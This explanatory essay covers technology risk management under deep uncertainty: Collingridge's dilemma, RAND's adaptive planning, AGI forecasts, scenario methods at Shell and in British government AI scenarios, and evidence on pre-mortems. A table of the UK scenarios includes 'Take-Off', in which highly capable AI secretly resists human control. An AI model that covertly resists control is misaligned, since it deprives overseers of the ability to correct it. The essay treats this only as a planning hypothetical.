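# Managing technology risk when prediction is limited: scenarios, small real-world tests, weak signals and resilience

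## Why some technology risks are hard to predict and hard to correct

Technology risk management is the practice of deciding whether, how and how fast to use a technology that may cause harm. The usual method, which comes from engineering and insurance, is to multiply the estimated probability of each harm by its severity and focus effort where the product is largest. This works for lifts and car tyres because they have long accident records. It works much less well for new technologies, especially those that spread through a whole economy and change how people behave as they spread. People have to decide whether to fund, license or forbid such a technology years before anyone can say what it will do. Planners have faced this problem in nuclear power, water supply and climate policy, and now face it in artificial intelligence (AI).

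### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists classify such problems by what the decision-maker knows about the odds. Under risk, she knows them. An insurer with a million similar drivers, for example, can predict quite closely how many will crash next year, though not which ones. Under uncertainty, she can list the possible outcomes and work out how each would affect her, but she has to judge the odds. A mining company that has to guess the price of copper in fifteen years knows how its profits depend on that price, but it has no frequency data from which to calculate the chance that the price will be high.

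*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model connects the driving forces, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. A later RAND summary, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), includes only the model and the probabilities in its definition. The shorter definition is enough for most purposes, since people can disagree about values even when they know every probability.

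In an example from the 2013 summary, the US Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to renew a law, passed after the attacks of September 2001, that guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses. Renewal could cost taxpayers money or save it, depending largely on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners after a big attack, and no record of past attacks could settle that. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury needed a number, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the law would be costly. RAND's analysts instead ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that almost any other assumption about compensation reversed the agencies' conclusion.

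### What makes a system hard to predict

Deep uncertainty often comes from the kind of system a technology enters. Herbert Simon (1962) defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. A financial market is complex in this sense, but a mechanical watch is not, even though it has many parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes the properties that make such systems hard to forecast, with several examples from AI.

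One reason is feedback, in which the output of a process returns as its input. Software that predicts house prices influences what sellers ask and buyers pay. If it overvalues homes on a street by 5% and both sellers and buyers follow it, next year's sales data will make its estimates look correct, and a model trained on those data will build on the error.

Emergence is the appearance of behaviour in the whole that nobody could read off the parts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had much the same structure as its predecessors and was a good deal larger. It turned out to be able to pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Its average error in predicting text was foreseeable, because that error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. Which abilities arrive at which point on the curve is much harder to say. The mathematician Terence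 Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to hold out against AI for several years at least. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them, where earlier models had managed 2%. By September 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the set, had declared even its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

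People also adapt to attempts to steer or measure them. Economists call one form of this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Developers have reason to tune a model to a well-known test, and test questions leak into training data, so scores can rise faster than ability.

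Lastly, some systems have thresholds, points past which a small further change has a large effect. Border closures may contain an outbreak one week but achieve very little two weeks later, once the disease has spread widely. Linked networks can pass a threshold together. For example, a power cut takes down internet connections, the lost connections cause further power cuts, and damage to a few components spreads to several systems.

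The evidence for these properties is uneven. Researchers have studied cascades in power and communication networks for years, but for AI agents inside banks or waterworks, Kolt and colleagues argue mostly from analogy and from what could happen. They also acknowledge that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

When a technology's consequences appear only with use, waiting to correct them often fails. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Researchers call this the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma.

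Technologies become hard to correct through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms invest capital in the technology, other systems come to depend on it, and rivals compete to improve the same design instead of looking for another. A lack of facts is not always the only obstacle to spotting risks early. It is also hard to get warnings heard where a few experts dominate a field or secrecy rules shield the key facts. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) gives the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an erroneous safe exposure limit.

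Collingridge took error to be unavoidable, so he asked which decisions leave people best placed when they turn out to be wrong, rather than how to improve forecasts. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on any one, and to prefer decisions they can correct at a low "control cost", the cost of applying the remedy to a mistake. He also advised them to prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people discover and repair a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision proves wrong.

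In an invented example, a country can meet forecast demand for electricity with one large power station at $1,000 million or with ten small ones at $120 million each, built one after another. If the demand arrives, the large station saves $200 million. If demand stops at three tenths of the forecast, the planner can stop after three small stations, having spent $360 million, which is $640 million less than the large station would have cost. The large station therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance of full demand is above 640/840, or about 76%. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree whether that chance is 50% or 90%. Collingridge's advice is to look at the cost of being wrong, which here favours the small stations. He accepted that this means giving up economies of scale.

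The example makes forecasting look more reliable than it was in real energy planning. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right. Because the forecast helped to produce that growth, its apparent accuracy cannot be used to test the planners' judgement.

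Some critics of this account read Collingridge as treating technology and society as separate things, with one acting on the other from outside. He replied in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its institutions. A more damaging objection, which Genus and Stirling share, is that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, even a veto, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against richer and better organised interests.

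Collingridge held that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. For fast-moving technologies, the most important objection is that small steps may be too slow. Climate change, for example, seems to require large changes sooner than small, reversible steps may deliver them. Genus and Stirling answer that many increments can have radical cumulative effects, but they concede that the tension between small steps and urgency remains. It probably does, since caution has little downside only when delay does little harm.

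### "Predict, then act" against "monitor and adapt"

Decision-makers conventionally start with the best available prediction and choose the action that suits it, an approach Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". It works when the prediction is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, the parties argue about the prediction instead of the decision, or settle on a plan that fails when events go another way. The alternative is to choose a first step, decide what to watch, and state in advance how the plan will change if the watched quantity passes a certain level.

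RAND compared a fixed plan with an adaptive one for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan from 2005 relied on a 75% increase in groundwater use and a 600% increase in recycled water, and it made no allowance for climate change. RAND's analysts simulated the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, costs and how well the agency carried it out. They counted a failure whenever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The fixed plan failed in nearly 120 futures. The analysts then kept the same first steps but added a rule that the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a preset threshold. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive version with some extra early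 investment in recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25.

These results come from a model and were reported by the people who promote the method, and 30 failures in 200 simulated futures does not mean a 15% chance of failure in the real one. In the same comparison, a fixed plan with every early improvement added would also have removed almost all of the vulnerability, without monitoring. But that plan would have been harder to carry out, and much of the effort would have gone into preparing for futures that never came. Monitoring made it possible to postpone that effort.

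Whether it is safe to wait depends on lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm. Aquifers and cities change slowly, so a check every five years can catch a growing gap between water supply and demand. If a shortage could develop in eighteen months, a five-year check would usually miss it. Kolt and colleagues conclude from epidemics that the case for forceful intervention can weaken as information improves, because by the time officials understand the problem, the intervention no longer works.

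Planners who lack a reliable prediction therefore need to do more than wait, and four methods can help them. They can write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of several possible futures, and look for robust options that do acceptably well in most of them. They can run staged trials, expanding a technology's use in limited steps and checking the results of each step before starting the next. They can watch for weak signals, early and ambiguous information that may point to a coming change. And they can build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks of any kind, keep essential functions going and recover. Where correction would come too late, they can also use precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proven its harm because the harm would be grave or irreversible.

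### How far anyone can predict AI

Forecasters have worked hard to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Sarma and colleagues reviewed these forecasting efforts for RAND in early 2026. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that people directed, checked and revised it, so their account is worth comparing with the studies they reviewed.

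The largest survey they rely on is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. A newer source is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, provides a third set of dates, taken here from its July 2026 question list.

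| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
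| Metaculus users, 2026 | The site's "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | The site's "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |

Definitions account for much of this spread. The two answers from 2023, which are 69 years apart, come from a single survey. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time economic deployment takes, but in a later chapter they attribute it to wording. The later explanation fits the survey better, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap between the medians apparently arose because one question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations. Some forecasters avoid the term AGI for this reason. *AI Futures*, a forecasting group, instead predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that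 the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Experts who share a definition can still disagree about when something will happen. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who all answered the same question, the middle half of the distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. In the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, so relying only on the panel's best forecaster would still leave much of the uncertainty.

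One of the panel's questions asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues shorten this to "solving", which makes the question sound harder than it was. The prize covers seven famous mathematical problems, six of them open at the time. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. OpenAI has since made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). If the claim amounts to a solution and survives checking, the solution will have arrived roughly fourteen years before the question's deadline.

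More measurement is of limited help because people disagree about what the measurements mean. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents considered the same hypothetical test results but disagreed about how much faster AI progress would become. The sample of 18 is too small to show how common each view is.

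Planners who extrapolate from past data also have to choose which period to use. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Both rates come from the same series of measurements, yet over two years the slower one multiplies the length by about 13 and the faster one by almost 300.

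Forecasts have also shifted a lot in a short time. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A planner might reasonably lean towards earlier dates on this evidence, but it comes from benchmarks, where Goodhart's law applies. An expert can underestimate test scores and still be about right on jobs or accidents.

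Some published percentages are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for events. Someone who answers 25% for rapid progress is predicting that a quarter of the panelists will choose it, and may think rapid progress itself much more or less likely. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), and also objected that the "slow" scenario already described something close to AGI. A commenter on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* noted that FRI had revised its report.

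### What forecasts still do well

Forecasting is still useful for well-specified questions that resolve within months, on which good forecasters are measurably accurate. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, as of October 2025. A forecaster would score 0.081 by always giving about 72% to the outcome that then occurred. Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of accuracy on events decades away or on unprecedented events, for which nobody has a track record.

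Some inputs to AI also grow at a fairly regular rate. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 according to Kolt and colleagues, and four- to sixfold according to Sarma and colleagues. A regulator can use such a trend to plan next year's staffing, but not to predict what the resulting models can do.

For the longer run, Sarma and colleagues suggest using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners may never agree on how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and being unprepared would be very damaging.

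## How scenarios are built

A scenario describes a possible event in enough detail to test a plan against. "War over Taiwan" is too vague, because a blockade calls for different ships and supplies than an invasion. Defence planners have to suppose how the war begins, which countries join it and what stops working first.

### What a scenario is

A scenario sets out one coherent future without predicting it. Saying that unemployment will reach recession levels by 2030 is a prediction, and giving that a 20% chance is a forecast. A scenario describes how unemployment might get that high. In one scenario from *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026), AI can do most remote office work from 2029, firms automate quickly, only half of the people they replace find new jobs, and tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. The office does not say how likely this is, but a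 labour ministry can still use the scenario to find out which of its programmes would run out of money.

A vision is a future somebody wants, such as a country where AI has shortened the working week without making anyone poorer. A worst case is the most harmful outcome planners take seriously. Planners can base a scenario on either, but if they write only worst cases, the most cautious plan will always look best, whatever its drawbacks.

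### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, gave the method its name in the 1950s. He wrote stories for the US military in the voice of someone living in the future. Meanwhile, in France, Gaston Berger was describing desirable futures to guide public policy.

The best-known early user of scenarios in business was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how its planners adopted Kahn's method and why it disappointed them at first. Wack, an economist, directed this work from 1971 to 1981, so he knew it well but also had a personal stake in it.

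While at Shell's French subsidiary, Wack combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas would come to market, and whether France would open up its oil trade. The four resulting futures suggested obvious but conflicting strategies. In 1971, four scenarios for the whole company had the same problem. Shell's managers were used to uncertainty and regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But they had geology to help them make those decisions, and the scenarios gave them no comparable help.

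Wack decided that the planners had neglected "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, the river will rise downstream within days. His team found similar elements in the oil market by comparing each producing country's reserves with the income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, while Indonesia did not have enough oil to meet its need for money. The team concluded that producers would hold back output and prices would jump, probably around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation.

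In 1972 they presented this to top managers along with a second group of scenarios, meant to show what would have to happen for the company's comfortable assumptions to hold. One of these scenarios depended on three very unlikely conditions. Explorers had to find enough oil in every region at once, producers had to pump it for money they didn't need, and there could never be any need for spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were only three such regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The case made to managers therefore relied partly on probabilities, even though the scenario method was designed for situations where forecasts fail.

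The presentations went well, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that planners had to change managers' picture of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that a scenario that left it unchanged was wasted, however good the document. He reworked the 1973 set with this in mind and announced a second article on short-term scenarios and their design. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, describes his twelve years of work as an effort to change the mindsets of Shell's management.

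The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios. It is unclear how much credit the method deserves. By 1973 Wack's team regarded the disruption as certain and only its timing, size and aftermath as open. They reached this forecast by studying the producers' interests, and might have reached it without writing any scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. If so, the oil shock is the wrong test, and supporters would need to show that Shell's managers made better decisions than they would have without the method.

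Nobody has shown independently that scenarios helped Shell. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from Shell itself, and we can't observe how the company would have done without them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the early scenarios had less effect than later ones, which were perhaps less farsighted but over which senior leaders had more ownership. Even then, the practice became established only after Shell had trained people and redesigned its planning system. Like most companies that write scenarios, according to strategy+business, Shell struggled to turn them into decisions.

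### Two uncertainties, many uncertainties or one story

Wack's French trial used a procedure that is still the simplest. Planners identify the decision they face and the year they care about, then list the forces that could affect the decision. They set aside the forces that matter little and those that are fairly predictable. From the rest they choose two, give each two contrasting outcomes, and combine these to get four futures. They then describe how the world could get from today to each one. The two uncertainties should be able to vary independently. If fast progress in AI nearly always went with a single dominant developer, two of the four futures would be very unlikely.

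The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts from those two uncertainties, speed and concentration, and adds other factors to build five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, a leading company stakes its future on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the run yields little, investors leave, and cheap AI tools spread through a society that has time to adapt. In the second, the run succeeds, but a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Slow progress therefore does not guarantee a safe future. The centre also states its assumptions, so readers can check them. Plateau assumes that progress has flattened by late 2026 for lack of data and money, but by then AI systems had solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems. The date was wrong, though shortages of data and money may still slow progress later.

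Two uncertainties are easy to remember but leave out a great deal. Morphological analysis, the second procedure, includes more. Planners list several uncertainties and the possible outcomes of each, then compare outcomes in pairs and remove the combinations that make no sense. Six uncertainties with five outcomes each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, which is far too many to read. But there are only 15 pairs of uncertainties, each with 25 pairs of outcomes, so a team can check them all in 375 judgements. Rejecting a pair of outcomes removes all 625 combinations that contain it, so one mistaken rejection discards hundreds of futures that nobody has examined. Checking pairs can also miss three outcomes that are compatible two at a time but impossible together, so someone still has to read the remaining combinations as whole futures.

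Planners can instead write a single detailed narrative. They describe the present, choose the next development they think most likely, work out who would react and how, and repeat this month by month or year by year. *AI 2027*, which AI Futures published in 2025, is the best-known example about AI. Planners notice gaps this way that they would miss in a grid, because they have to say who did what and when. But each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening, although it may seem more convincing than a vague one.

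Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that every approach, including computer modelling, ends in narrative, because people have to be able to imagine themselves in a future before they act on it. They also warn that a narrative guarantees nothing, and that other people can change its meaning or hijack it once it is public.

### Working back from success and from failure

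In backcasting, people choose an outcome they want and work back from it to the present. For AI policy, the Government Office for Science advises departments to describe the 2030 they want, map the actions needed to reach it, and separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence.

Suppose the goal is for every hospital to be able to run for a day without its AI systems by December 2030. Staff need 12 months of drills, hospitals need 12 months before that to buy back-up equipment, and a regulator needs 18 months before that to write the equipment standard. The regulator therefore has to start by June 2027. Someone planning forwards from today could easily put the standard off, because nothing would go wrong in 2027 without it. Townend and colleagues caution that working out what needs to happen does not show that anyone can make it happen, which often depends on whether the public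 accepts the goal.

A pre-mortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, asks people to assume that a plan has failed and explain why. It needs only a plan and the people who know it. The leader tells them that two years have passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. They take turns reading these out until they have read them all, then revise the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Writing alone keeps people from following the first speaker, and because everyone is told to assume the plan failed, nobody has to appear disloyal by doubting it. Psychologists have tested whether imagining the failure as a fact helps people find more reasons for it.

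A team can run a pre-mortem inside each of its scenarios. In a scenario where AI investment has collapsed, the hospital plan may have failed because the supplier went bankrupt. In one where AI has become far better than doctors, the plan may have failed because staff had stopped practising without AI.

### The British AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the steps. The team began with 27 uncertain factors, such as market structure and public sentiment, and grouped them into five uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, one extreme was AI that only responds to requests under human oversight,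 and the other was an early AGI that sets its own goals.

Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Rejecting a single pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations. For example, ruling out very capable AI that few people use would have removed eight futures, although the Government Office for Science conceded in 2026 that law, culture or limited access could produce such a world.

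Experts then voted on the 13 and chose five that they considered sufficiently diverse and interesting. These ranged from AI Disappoints, in which progress slows and investors look elsewhere, to Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. A department could cover five scenarios in a workshop, but the vote discarded eight others that had passed the coherence test, and some of those could still be likely even if they interested the experts less.

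The office called the two extremes unrealistically binary. In the June 2026 edition, it scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 to allow for futures between them. After reviewers commented on the first set of uncertainties, it also separated job losses and AI adoption, bringing the total to six. AI can be widely used without causing widespread unemployment, and one of the new futures depends on that distinction.

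| Future | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and AI changes less than people expected | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely available models catch up and criminals exploit them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 5 | 5 |
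| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists human control | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score for security means AI systems act as intended and stay under control. The scores are relative, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond 2026 levels.

With only five futures, some uncertainties vary together. Take-Off is the only future with extremely capable AI and also the only one with a security score of 1. If a policy fails in Take-Off, a department cannot tell whether it failed because the AI was so capable or because people lost control of it. To find out, the department would have to write a sixth future in which AI is just as capable but well controlled.

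In both editions, the Government Office for Science left out any new action by the British government. This helps a department test a proposed law, because the law's effects are not already part of the story. But the office admitted of the first set that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, shared safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the British government has presumably taken some action.

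The first set contained no largely benign future because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require policy. The set gave departments plenty of problems to work on, but it risked making AI look worse than the evidence warranted. The office added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

The office also declined to estimate how likely each future is. This spares departments an argument that nobody can settle, and makes it harder for them to prepare only for the most likely one. But some spending decisions still depend on those likelihoods. If a safeguard costs £100 million and would save £2 billion in Take-Off and nothing in the other futures, it is worth buying on expected cost only if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. An official who approves or rejects it on those grounds has implicitly judged whether the chance is that high.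 The office couldn't simply have divided 100% among the five futures, because it expects the real future to mix elements of them all. That will also make it difficult to show in 2030 that the set was wrong.

### What "plausible" means, and to whom

For the first set, the Government Office for Science counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it spoke to generally felt that it could happen. These 2023 judgements dated quickly. The low extreme for 2030 was AI that only responds to requests. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so the low end of the range was obsolete four years before 2030. The office had warned that parts of the work might soon date.

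It also required the parts of a scenario to fit together and the narrative to explain how the world got there. These are useful tests, but a future can pass both and still be very unlikely. Experts who reject a combination as implausible are judging its probability to be low without saying how low. One may draw the line at one in ten and another at one in a thousand, and a vote will not reveal the difference. Townend and colleagues think a set of scenarios should cover the full range of what is possible, including speculative or improbable futures. This seems right for technologies that could do grave harm, since a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe can deserve more preparation than a probable nuisance. A panel could agree on a rough minimum probability, such as keeping any future to which a quarter of its members give at least a 1% chance. That would openly reintroduce some forecasting.

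Scenarios also depend heavily on who helps build them. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the 2023 work. Members of the public only discussed the five scenarios, in an exercise that the Government Office for Science considered too small and too quick. They ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits. The 2026 set again drew on experts from government, universities and industry. The office acknowledges that the set's framing is technological and political, and leaves departments to develop topics such as loneliness and job quality further. It also suggests asking how someone in another part of the world would read the scenarios. A software developer in Nairobi might see the Open Frontier scenario, with its cheap Chinese models, as mostly good news.

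Leaving people out can make scenarios less accurate as well as less fair. Shell's managers had assumed that oil producers would keep pumping as much as the West wanted, which Wack called "a kind of Western cultural imperialism". His planners did better when they asked what Iran would gain by doing so, and decided that in Iran's place they too would raise prices and perhaps cut production.

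## Whether imagining scenarios improves judgement

Wack's planners did well when they put themselves in Iran's place, but one success cannot show that scenarios usually help. Supporters claim that scenarios make people consider more possibilities, help them judge probabilities better, and leave organisations better off. These claims need separate evidence. For example, someone who has just imagined a war, a boom and a pandemic is considering more possibilities than before, but may have a worse idea of how likely each one is.

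Scenario planning spread long before anyone tested it. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using it. More than thirty years later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether it influenced managers' judgement, and all three used students.

### Whether people consider more

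Psychologists often measure open-mindedness about the future by asking people to estimate a range. A manager might be 90% confident that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 10%. If four in ten of her 90% ranges miss the true figure, she has been overconfident and should have made them wider.

In two experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic problem of their choice, such as profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He had no control group, so they may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. Wider ranges are also not always better, since a range of 0% to 100% for market share always includes the true value but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

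Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People tend to find detailed stories too believable, so a detailed story about an unexpected future makes them less sure of the future they expected. If he was right, the bias that helps scenarios broaden people's thinking also distorts their estimates of probability.

An experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996 had the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject. In the third student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was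 worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but self-ratings are weak evidence of better decisions.

Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts making real decisions. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had invited executives, officials and academics to judge proposed roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. In the two workshops that measured confidence, experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, after working through one that the researchers had assigned them at random, and again after hearing from the groups that had used the others.

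Many of the experts changed their judgements, but scenarios did not make them generally more or less confident. Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the start and the end, altering their advice, their confidence or both. They were "highly certain" in 46% of cases both before and after. Experts at an ocean port changed about 70% of 285 judgements, while their average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 out of 1.

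How the experts changed their minds depended on the scenario. Those who found an investment useful in their assigned future came to favour it more in reality, and those who found it wasteful came to favour it less. This is a mixed result for the method. Working through a scenario may have taught an expert something about a port that holds in any future. But scenarios were assigned at random, so reading one gave her no evidence that its future was coming. If she supported the port because that future now felt real, the exercise misled her. Hearing from the other groups was meant to correct this.

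After using several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making some investments, as Collingridge would have advised. The researchers could not keep a control group because the agencies wanted everyone's opinion. A day of discussion with other experts might have had some of the same effects without scenarios.

### The "30 per cent" claim about pre-mortems

The evidence for pre-mortems, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why, is weaker than usually described. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied "prospective hindsight", or imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* says they found that it increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

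*The premortem*, a summary of this research, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons people gave, so they cannot have found that people identified correct reasons more often. A team whose list grows from ten reasons to thirteen has 30% more reasons, but all three new ones may be wrong. People gave fuller explanations when they treated an outcome as certain, and placing it in the past rather than the future seems to have made little difference, so hindsight itself may not have helped.

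Later researchers measured confidence instead. In a 2010 study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students had thought.

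*Problems with Premortems* (2021) also reports that the exercise reduces overconfidence, but that it led people to blame their imagined failures on bad luck or the weather more than on their own skill or effort. A team that does this may become less confident but no better prepared, because it has listed mainly causes it cannot change. The leader could ask each person for at least one reason within the team's control, though nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough.

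### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Each step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. A reader may find every step of a five-step story convincing, but if each step is 80% likely, the story has about a 33% chance of coming true.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it contains more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the breakdown alone. The invasion made the breakdown easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. Psychologists call this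 error the conjunction fallacy. Even without added detail, people who imagine or explain a possible event tend to think it more likely afterwards.

Dividing a future into several versions, which is called unpacking, can also inflate the probability people give it. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI progress will stall by 2030. A colleague then asks her separately about stalls caused mainly by a data shortage, a financial crash, a war over Taiwan and regulation. She answers 15%, 12%, 8% and 10%, which add up to 45%. Unpacking can help if she had overlooked a cause and 30% was too low. But if she also unpacks the futures in which progress continues, she may reach 90% for those, bringing her total to 135%.

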